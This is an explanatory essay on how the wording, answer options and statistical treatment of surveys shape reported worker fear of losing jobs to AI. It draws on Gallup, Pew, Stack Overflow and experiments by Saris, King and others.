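The 43% may not come from a question about an immediate threat. SiliconANGLE also reports that the share who were extremely or very concerned about the role generative AI will play in their careers ran from 35% of baby boomers to 48% of millennials, which would average out at about 43%. If the two results are the same, "immediate threat" is a journalist's or press officer's summary of answers about career concerns. Confirming this would require KPMG's questionnaire.

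Changing the answer options between surveys can also distort a trend. Stack Overflow reported that 87% of developers had some level of trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but the 14,304 people who answered in 2026 chose from rewritten options.

| Trust in AI's output, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
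| When the respondent can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or doesn't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. Nearly half of respondents chose the third, which requires very little trust, since a developer who checks every line could choose it truthfully. Counting only those who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, lower than the previous year's 31%. So the 2026 answers could show that trust almost tripled or fell by a quarter, depending on which options count as trust.

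Some of the 56-point rise may be real, since AI tools improved a great deal during the year and 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. But the two surveys can't show how much came from better tools and how much from the new sentences.

Rewriting Stack Overflow's question about job threat in the same way could produce a similar jump. If the new options included "AI threatens my job if my employer wants to cut costs" and "AI threatens my job only if I stop learning", many of the developers who answered "no" in 2025 could choose one of them without being any more afraid than before.

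Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) put a similar statement about "automation and AI" to 2,000 Americans. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports that the share who agreed was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003 and the share who answered "don't know" was 18 points higher, while the share who disagreed was about the same. GovAI's researchers list three possible causes: the different name for the technology, the move from telephone interviews to an online form, and a change in people's opinions.

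### Experiments on the form of the answers

A split-sample experiment can separate the effect of a question's wording from the effects of when and how the survey was done. Researchers randomly divide one sample in half and give each half a different version of the question, in the same weeks and by the same method. If the results differ by more than chance allows, the wording must be the reason. Gallup ran such an experiment in 2017, comparing a five-year horizon with a 20-year one.

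The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has tested agree-disagree items and "don't know" options by giving different respondents different versions of a question. In 1974, it gave some respondents an agree-disagree statement about women's participation in politics and asked others to choose between two opposing views. In a separate test about how courts treat criminals, it offered only some respondents an explicit "don't know" option. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported the results in their 1981 book on question wording. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the form of the question changed the answers in both tests, and generally did so again when the survey repeated them in 1982. The effects are therefore unlikely to be a product of one year's news.

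Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) takes from Schuman and Presser's book the advice to offer "don't know" when the aim is to collect informed opinion. A pollster asking about job threat should therefore offer it to find out how many workers have a settled expectation, but might leave it out to find out which way everyone leans, accepting that some of the answers are guesses.

Adding a middle answer can lower the share of people who say they are likely to lose their jobs, because some people with weak views choose it. Suppose 40 of 100 accountants call losing their job likely and 60 call it unlikely. The pollster then asks a matching group the same question with "neither likely nor unlikely" added, and 30 people choose it, 12 who would otherwise have said "likely" and 18 who would have said "unlikely". The share who call job loss likely falls from 40% to 28%, although the two groups hold the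 same opinions. The ratio of "likely" to "unlikely" answers is still two to three, so in this example it is a better basis for comparison than the percentage.

The order of the options can matter too, because some people stop at the first answer they find acceptable. On a printed or online list, this favours options near the top. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people may instead favour the last ones, which are freshest in their memory. Islam and colleagues list their five sentences from gloomiest to most hopeful, so hurried students would have read the gloomy ones first. Reversing the order for a random half of the students would have shown whether this mattered.

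The most thorough evidence on agree-disagree items comes from the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in many countries. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) analysed four experiments from two rounds of the survey in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. Each person answered the same questions twice, about an hour apart, and randomly assigned groups got different answer options the second time. In most countries, each group had more than 500 people.

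Saris and colleagues then estimated the "quality" of each version, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects the opinion the question is meant to measure. The rest comes from random error and from people's habits in using a particular kind of scale.

One of the experiments included a question about job security, averaged here over ten countries.

| Version | Answers | Quality |
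|---|---|---|
| The statement "My job is secure" | Four, from "not at all true" to "very true" | 0.58 |
| A question about how secure the job is | Four, from "not at all secure" to "very secure" | 0.80 |
| A question about how secure the job is | 0 to 10 | 0.82 |

The difference came from random error, because people responded less consistently to the statement than to the direct questions. The difference also varied between countries. In Slovenia, the statement scored 0.21 and the four-answer question 0.69. Belgium was the exception, with the statement scoring higher (0.88) than the question (0.52).

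Low quality weakens the links that researchers look for. If one measure is free of error, the correlation they observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the other measure's quality. Suppose that the true correlation between job insecurity and thoughts of leaving is 0.5. Researchers who use the statement would find

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.58} \approx 0.38$$

and those who use the four-answer question would find about 0.45. Some of the modest correlations in studies of AI and job insecurity may therefore be modest because of the questions.

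The answer options in the job security experiment said "true" rather than "agree", and the statement always came first, in the main interview. But Saris and colleagues found larger gaps in experiments that used actual agree-disagree options and put the direct question first. On whether to admit more immigrants, direct questions with four answers had an average quality of 0.85 to 0.89 across 23 countries, compared with about 0.5 for agree-disagree items with five answers. On the consequences of immigration, quality fell as the agree-disagree scale got longer, from 0.44–0.47 with five points to 0.27–0.35 with seven and 0.21–0.32 with eleven. This is a reason to be cautious about the seven-point scales in research on AI anxiety.

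An agree-disagree item takes more steps to answer than a direct question. A nurse who reads "My job is fairly safe from AI" must decide how safe her job is and then choose a level of agreement. If she thinks her job is completely safe, she might strongly agree, or she might disagree because "fairly" is too weak. "Strongly agree" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that her job is very safe or that she is very sure of her answer.

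More than 100 studies have also found that some people agree with almost any statement. Saris and colleagues list three explanations: politeness, deference to the researchers' apparent opinion, and a habit of looking for reasons to accept a claim before looking for reasons to reject it. Mixing in statements worded the opposite way, including negated ones, doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves these people to the middle of the scale, where they may not belong.

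Earlier comparisons of the two formats gave mixed results, so the evidence against agree-disagree items isn't conclusive. Still, four experiments in many countries are substantial evidence, and Lelkes and Weiss (2015) point out in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study, a major survey of US voters, has rewritten questions in the direct form. The experiments show how precisely each format measures an opinion, but not whether switching formats would raise or lower the share of workers who see a threat.

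Saris and colleagues recognise that if a survey has long used agree-disagree items, switching would break its trend. One solution they suggest is to run both versions in the same round, each with a random group. Stack Overflow could have done this in 2026 by giving some developers the old trust options, which would have shown directly how many points of the rise came from the new options.

### Experiments on AI and jobs

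The newest experiments on AI and job threat vary what people read before they answer. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a given year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Respondents then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated how worried they were about losing work.

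*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a UC Merced news article, reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent change. According to the abstract of their paper, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts together raised concern about technological unemployment, but earlier dates generally didn't raise it more than later ones.

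The evidence that the date itself mattered is weak. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two groups barely differ from each other. The safer conclusion is that reading any forecast made people slightly more concerned. A poll that opens with a paragraph about experts' predictions may therefore find a little more fear than one that doesn't.

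The wording of a forecast may matter as well as its content. *The Information Framing Effect of "AI Unemployment"* (2024) describes a series of Chinese experiments in which participants read about AI unemployment either as a frequency (such as "30 out of every 100 workers") or as a probability (such as "a 30% chance"). Those who read the probability were more willing to recommend jobs that involve frequent work with AI. Since the two versions give the same information, the frequency probably made AI seem more threatening, perhaps because it brings actual people to mind.

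*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested the effect of using generative AI rather than receiving information about it. In an online experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some participants used the technology. Using it did not make people think their own risk was higher, and it gave them a more positive view of the technology. The result makes it less likely that fear comes from a first encounter with AI. It doesn't contradict the link between frequent use and fear in Gallup's panel, because a short trial is very different from watching a program do part of your job every day for a year.

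*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) reports a larger experiment on information, conducted in early 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany about digital technologies and automation. Respondents were aged 18 to 55 and either employed or looking for work. Without extra information, more than half expected automation to raise unemployment overall, and a little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about becoming unemployed themselves within five years.

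One randomly chosen group first read that new technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, with evidence from a study of robots in 17 countries. This lowered their concern about overall unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, which would reduce the share of respondents above a cut-off from 50% to about 44% if the answers followed a bell curve. It did not significantly change their concern about their own jobs. A second group read that robots had shifted work from less to more qualified workers. This had little effect, probably because most people already believed it.

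The first text may have had little effect on people's fears about their own jobs because those fears have different sources from concern about the whole economy. Arntz and colleagues found that concern about one's own job was associated with features of the job, such as routine tasks, and with past unemployment. Concern about the whole economy had much weaker links to people's jobs, and the two kinds of concern were almost unrelated (a correlation below 0.1). A payroll clerk can accept that robots haven't reduced total employment and still expect software to replace her. If this also holds for chatbots, the news will affect polls about jobs in general more than polls about people's own jobs.

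Arntz and colleagues also gave a fourth group the automation questions after a set of questions on government policy, while the other groups got them before. They found no notable effect. This is mildly reassuring for long questionnaires, but they tested the order of whole blocks of questions, not of the answer options within a question.

Even these samples are small for the effects being measured. Arntz and colleagues cite a rule that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations requires about 700 people per group. Menon and Zhang had about 610, so they would miss an effect of that size about one time in four.

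In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told a representative sample of American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, the kind of figure a professional might read in the press. This changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. The results concern politics more than job threat, but they show that such figures can change other survey answers, so a questionnaire that quotes them should do so at the end.

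The Bangladeshi survey is an example of this problem. Before the survey, Islam and colleagues held a seminar to introduce students to AI, including its risks and what it might mean for their careers. A talk by university staff is probably more persuasive than a paragraph on a screen. The seminar could have raised or lowered the students' anxiety, but the survey had no comparison group of students who skipped it. Some respondents may not have attended, since the questionnaire was also handed out in classrooms, the library and the student lounge.

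GovAI's 2018 survey tested the wording of its questions by asking random groups of about 500 people which of ten applications use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with each group given one term. The term made a significant difference to the answers for nine applications, including industrial robots, Google Search and driverless cars, but not for social robots (GovAI, *Appendix C*).

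Changing the name of the technology doesn't always change people's opinions. In another of GovAI's experiments, respondents rated whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, and their answers did not differ significantly. Neither experiment was about jobs, and none of the experiments described here compared "ChatGPT" or "AI chatbot" with "AI" in a question about losing work. Comparisons between surveys suggest that the name matters, but the surveys that name ChatGPT also differ from the others in date and answer options.

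GovAI tested whether the time horizon changes answers to a question about jobs. One random group rated the statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate, with no time frame, and three others rated the same statement for the next 10, 20 or 50 years. On average, every group leaned towards disagreeing, and the differences between groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. About a quarter of each group answered "don't know".

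In Gallup's experiment, by contrast, the longer horizon doubled the share of workers who expected to lose their own job. The two results are compatible, because over time more jobs may be created than destroyed, or fewer. A result from one question shouldn't be assumed to hold for another, since the same change in wording can greatly affect answers about a worker's own job and barely affect answers about jobs in general.

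Some respondents also don't read the options carefully. In GovAI's survey, some people in the "robotics" group failed to tick the options that contained the word "robots". Among those who finished faster than the median of 13 minutes, the quickest were the most likely to miss them. Long sentence-style options take longer to read than "worried" or "not worried", so respondents are probably more likely to read them carelessly.

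### Testing the options of a job-threat question

None of these experiments varied only the answer options of a question about losing a job to AI. Saris and colleagues come closest with "My job is secure", but that item doesn't mention technology, and their published results cover the quality of the answers, not how many people felt insecure. The gap is surprising, since Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, describe a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies. They warn that results depend heavily on how a question is framed, and that researchers make too little use of validated measures.

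A pollster could test the effect of the answer options by asking every respondent, "How likely do you think it is that AI will cost you your job within the next five years?" and randomly assigning each person to one of four sets of options. The first set would have four options, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The second would add a midpoint to those four, the third would add "not sure" instead, and the fourth would offer only "likely" and "unlikely". Because everything else would be the same, differences between the groups would show how each set of options affects the result.

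The main requirement is enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%, each version needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

respondents, before any allowance for weighting. The 1.96 is the usual 95% standard, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Four versions would take about 4,400 people, less than a fifth of the 23,717 employees in Gallup's February 2026 survey. Gallup's August telephone poll is too small for the purpose. With its 507 workers split into halves, a difference of less than about 11 points would usually go unnoticed.

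## Comparing results obtained on different scales

Until a pollster runs an experiment like that, comparing published results means comparing answers to questions that differ in several ways at once. The main questions appear below, from the lowest result to the highest.

| Who answered, and when | Whose job | Time horizon | Answer options | Counted as a threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
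| US employees, Gallup's panel, 2023 to 2026 | Own | Five years | Graded likelihood | "Very likely" | 3–4% |
| Developers, Stack Overflow, 2025 | Own | None | Yes, no, not sure | Yes | 15% |
| US medical learning specialists, October 2024 | Own | None | Five, agree to disagree | Agree or strongly agree | 15% |
| US employees, Gallup's panel, February 2026 | Own | Five years | Graded likelihood | "Very" or "somewhat likely" | 18% |
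| US workers who had heard of ChatGPT, Pew, July 2023 | Own | 20 years | Major, minor or no impact, not sure | Major impact | 19% |
| US workers, Hartley survey, 2025–26 | Own | Two years | 0 to 100% | No cut-off | Mean of 20% |
| Developers, Devographics, summer 2026 | Own career | Five years | Five, very likely to very unlikely | "Very" or "somewhat likely" | 26% |
| US workers, Gallup's telephone poll, August 2026 | Own | "Near future" | Worried, not worried | Worried | 27% |
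| Indian radiologists, mid-2024 | Radiologists' | Ten years | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 4 or 5 | 28% |
| US workers, Pew, October 2024 | Own opportunities | "Long run" | More, fewer, not much difference, not sure | Fewer | 32% |
| Radiography students in Ghana, mid-2024 | Own future job | "Someday" | Agree, neutral, disagree | Agree | 38% |
| Listeners to an AI podcast, 2025 | Jobs in general | Part of the options | Four sentences | Threat now or within two years | 67% |
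| US adults, Pew, June 2026 | All US jobs | 20 years | More, fewer, not much difference, not sure | Fewer | 71% |
| Pharmacists in the Emirates, late 2024 | Own role | None | Yes, no | Yes | 72% |

### The threshold model

A statistical model can put some of these percentages on a common scale. It assumes that each worker has an unobserved level of perceived threat, and that an answer shows only which thresholds this level has passed. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) explains thresholds using age. Each person has an exact age, but when a survey asks whether they are elderly, middle-aged, a young adult or a child, the answer gives only a range. Similarly, a worker answers "somewhat likely" when her perceived threat is above the threshold for that answer and below the one for "very likely".

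The cumulative probit model assumes that these levels follow a bell curve. If the average level is μ and the standard deviation is 1, the share of people who choose answer *k* or a higher one is

$$P(\text{answer} \ge k) = \Phi(\mu - \tau_k)$$

where τ_k is the threshold for answer *k*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The units are arbitrary, so the average worker can be placed at 0. If 16% of people choose an answer or a higher one, its threshold is then about 1, because 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the average.

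The model can estimate only the difference between μ and τ from a percentage. The results for Emirati pharmacists (72%) and learning specialists (15%) are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The pharmacists may be more afraid (a higher μ), or their question may have been easier to say yes to (a lower τ), but the two percentages alone aren't enough to determine how much of the gap comes from each.

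The formula is closely related to the graded response model, which Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed for tests. Earlier test theory had dealt only with answers that have two outcomes, such as right and wrong, and she extended it to several ordered ones. In its bell-curve version, the chance that person *i* chooses answer *k* or higher on question *j* is

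$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k \mid \theta_i) = \Phi\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})\big)$$

Here θ_i is the person's own level, b_jk is the threshold, and the slope a_j measures how sharply the question separates people with high and low levels. Averaging this over a workforce whose levels follow a bell curve gives the first formula, with

$$\tau_{jk} = \frac{a_j b_{jk}}{\sqrt{1 + a_j^2}}$$

Researchers therefore can't estimate the slope and the threshold separately from one published percentage. They need each person's answers to several questions, the "response pattern" in Samejima's title. Many researchers use the logistic curve, which is similar to the bell curve, and SAS's software manual, *The IRT Procedure*, gives both versions. The choice seldom matters much. King and colleagues tried several alternatives, some of them based on graded response models, and got similar results.

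A question that measures an attitude poorly understates changes in it over time. Saris and colleagues put the quality of the item "My job is secure" at 0.58, so a change of 0.2 standard deviations in workers' real sense of security would show up as a change of only about 0.15 in their answers (0.2 × √0.58).

### A worked example

The example uses Saad's 27% who worry, Kemp's 18% who answer "very" or "somewhat likely", and the top of Makridis's range, 4%, who answer "very likely". It assumes that all three answers reflect one attitude in one group of workers, and that everyone's fear then rises by 0.2 standard deviations.

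| Answer | Share in 2026 | Threshold | Share after the rise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 27% | 0.61 | 34% | 7 points |
| Very or somewhat likely | 18% | 0.92 | 24% | 6 points |
| Very likely | 4% | 1.75 | 6% | 2 points |

The same change in opinion raises the three shares by 7, 6 and 2 percentage points, because more people are close to a threshold near the middle of the bell curve than to one far out. The order is reversed for proportional increases, with the share answering "very likely" growing by half and the share who are worried by about a quarter. A journalist could therefore make the same change sound large or small using either percentage points or proportional increases.

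Equal increases in points can also reflect very different changes in opinion. In this model, a rise from 1% to 4% requires a change of 0.58 standard deviations, while a rise from 48% to 51% requires only 0.08. It is therefore better to compare trends in standard deviations than in points. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of American psychologists concerned about job replacement rose from 27% to 38%, a change of 0.31. Worry in Gallup's survey rose from 20% to 27% a year later, a change of 0.23. Gallup's sample is too small to show that psychologists' fear grew faster.

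### Testing the assumptions

Gallup's questions about worry and likelihood do not appear to measure one attitude, because the answers shifted by different amounts. Both percentages were 13% in 2017, which puts both thresholds at 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, so a shift in a common attitude should have kept the percentages equal. By 2026, worry had risen by the equivalent of 0.51 standard deviations and expected job loss by 0.21.

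Sampling error could only just account for the difference. If Gallup's 2017 telephone poll was about as large as its later ones, the shift in worry was probably between 0.28 and 0.75. The shift in expected job loss would be 0.28, the bottom of that range, if the panel's figure rose from 18% in February to 20% by August.

Poor measurement of likelihood is a less plausible explanation. The slope alone could account for the difference only if at most 17% of the variation in answers to the likelihood question reflected the attitude, and Saris and colleagues found about 50% even for agree-disagree items. Probably either worry has grown faster than expectations of job loss, or workers now use the word "worried" more readily. Gallup could find out more by asking the same panel members both questions every year.

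The model also assumes that everyone's fear rises by the same amount, but the results by age contradict this. According to Astro Awani, worry among workers aged 18 to 44 rose by 24 points between 2017 and 2026. That is a rise from about 10% to 34%, or 0.87 standard deviations. If this group was about half of all workers, worry among older workers rose from about 16% to about 20%, or only 0.15 standard deviations. The average shift of 0.51 would have put older workers at about 31%.

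A rise in fear may also be concentrated in a few people. Suppose that seven workers in 100 go from calm to certain that AI will take their job, and the rest don't change their minds. All three shares in the example would rise by seven points, to 34%, 25% and 11%. The share answering "very likely" is therefore the best way to tell a little more fear in everyone from a lot more in a few, but headlines rarely include it.

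Differences in samples and dates also affect the thresholds. The example combines a telephone poll from August with a panel survey from February. Given each survey's sampling error, the gap between the thresholds for "worried" and "somewhat likely" could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. For the self-selected samples in the table, the average level is also unknown. Stack Overflow's 15%, for example, gives a threshold of 1.04 for its own respondents, but nobody knows how their average compares with that of other developers.

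For professionals, a conversion calculated from all workers can be badly wrong. In Gallup's 2017 experiment, asking about the next 20 years instead of the next five doubled the share of workers who expected to lose their job from 13% to 26%, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 0.48 standard deviations. Among college graduates, 5% expected to lose their job within five years. Applying the same correction to them predicts 12% over 20 years, but the actual share was probably close to 26%.

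The questions about jobs in general don't belong on this scale. In Arntz and colleagues' survey, concern about jobs in general was only weakly related to concern about one's own job, so converting Pew's 71% into a level of personal fear would be meaningless.

### Anchoring vignettes

Even when two groups get an identical question, they may interpret the answer options differently. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, the Indian state whose people live longest and also report the most illness. They also suggest that people in a country with a low life expectancy might call anyone over 40 elderly. Ranking countries by age according to how many people call themselves elderly would then give the wrong order.

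King and colleagues' remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Everyone reads the same description, so apart from random error, any difference in their ratings of that person must come from how they use the scale. The researcher can then compare each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people.

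King and colleagues tried this in June 2002 with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. They asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Mexican voters had recently removed their governing party in a free election, yet the Mexicans reported less say than the Chinese. The ranking reversed when the answers were adjusted using vignettes about people with different degrees of influence. The least influential was a man who cannot vote and suffers in silence, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. These surveys were a trial for later national ones, so the result describes only the people who took part.

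To see how vignettes could work for job threat, suppose a pollster asks a lawyer and a copywriter how likely they are to lose their job to AI within five years. Both also rate the same risk for two fictional workers, Anna and Bram. Anna's employer will certainly replace a randomly chosen 5% of its staff with AI, and Bram's will replace 25% in the same way.

| | Own job | Anna | Bram | Own position |
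|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Somewhat likely | Somewhat likely | Very likely | Level with Anna |
| Copywriter | Not too likely | Not at all likely | Not too likely | Level with Bram |

With the usual cut-off, the pollster would count the lawyer as seeing a threat and the copywriter as seeing none, although the vignettes show that the copywriter thinks she is in more danger.

One of the method's two assumptions, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the person in the vignette. People may not do this when they rate threats to their jobs. A manager who calls a 25% risk "somewhat likely" for Bram may call the same risk "not too likely" for herself because she doesn't want to think about it.

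The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of danger in the vignette. A description such as "Bram's agency now sends him a chatbot's drafts to correct" would probably violate it, because some respondents would take it as a sign that Bram will be dismissed and others as a sign that the agency still needs him. Stating the share of staff who will lose their jobs leaves much less room for disagreement.

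Vignettes lengthen a questionnaire only slightly. King and colleagues suggest splitting four vignettes among random quarters of the sample, so each person gets only one extra question. The researcher estimates the thresholds from the whole sample and uses them to correct everyone's answers. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* adds ways to choose the most informative vignettes. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* notes that researchers in economics and health, among other fields, now use the technique. None of the surveys in the opening table reports using it. It would be most useful for comparisons between countries, such as between Indian and Italian radiologists.

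Some subjects have an outside standard that makes vignettes unnecessary. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives the examples of comparing reports of voting with public records and descriptions of health with medical tests. Researchers can compare expectations of job loss with whether people later lose their jobs, but they have to wait years to do so, and they have no outside standard for worry.

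### An average chance and a share of workers

The table's 20% from Hartley and colleagues is an average of workers' estimates, while Gallup's 18% is a share of workers, so the two figures are less comparable than they look. An example with 100 invented workers illustrates the difference. Each worker estimates their chance of losing their job and also chooses one of Gallup's answers, and all of them use "likely" for any chance above 50%.

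| Chance of losing the job | Workers | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | Not at all likely |
| 10% | 20 | Not too likely |
| 40% | 16 | Not too likely |
| 60% | 14 | Somewhat likely |
| 80% | 4 | Very likely |

In a group of 100 workers, the mean estimate of the chance of losing one's job is 20%, and 18 workers call the loss likely. The mean is a forecast of job losses, since 20 workers will lose their jobs if the estimates are accurate. The 18% is not a forecast, because only about 12 of those losses would fall on the workers who called the loss likely, and the other eight would fall on workers who answered "not too likely".

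The mean chance of job loss that workers report can't be calculated from the share who call the loss likely, or the reverse. If all 100 workers in a survey put their chance at 20%, the mean would be 20% and nobody would call the loss likely. If 18 workers put it above 50% and the other 82 at 50% or below, the mean could be anything from about 9% to 59%.

The two figures also respond to different changes. If the 46 calm workers raised their estimate from 0% to 10%, the mean would rise to almost 25% and the share would stay at 18%. If ten of the workers at 40% moved to 60% instead, the mean would rise by only two points, to 22%, but the share would rise to 28%. The share also depends on what people mean by "somewhat likely". If the 16 workers at 40% described their own estimate that way, the share would be 34%.

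The mean answer can differ widely from the share of answers above 50%. Among AI users in Hartley and colleagues' survey, the mean was 25%, but only 10% of answers were above 50%.

The surveys also use different time horizons, two years for Hartley and colleagues and five for Gallup. If the risk for each of the 100 invented workers stayed the same from year to year, their mean chance over five years would be about 33%, and 34 of them would be above 50%. Gallup's five-year figure is much lower, at 18%. The surveys therefore no longer seem to agree once the horizons match, although the invented workers may be unlike real ones.
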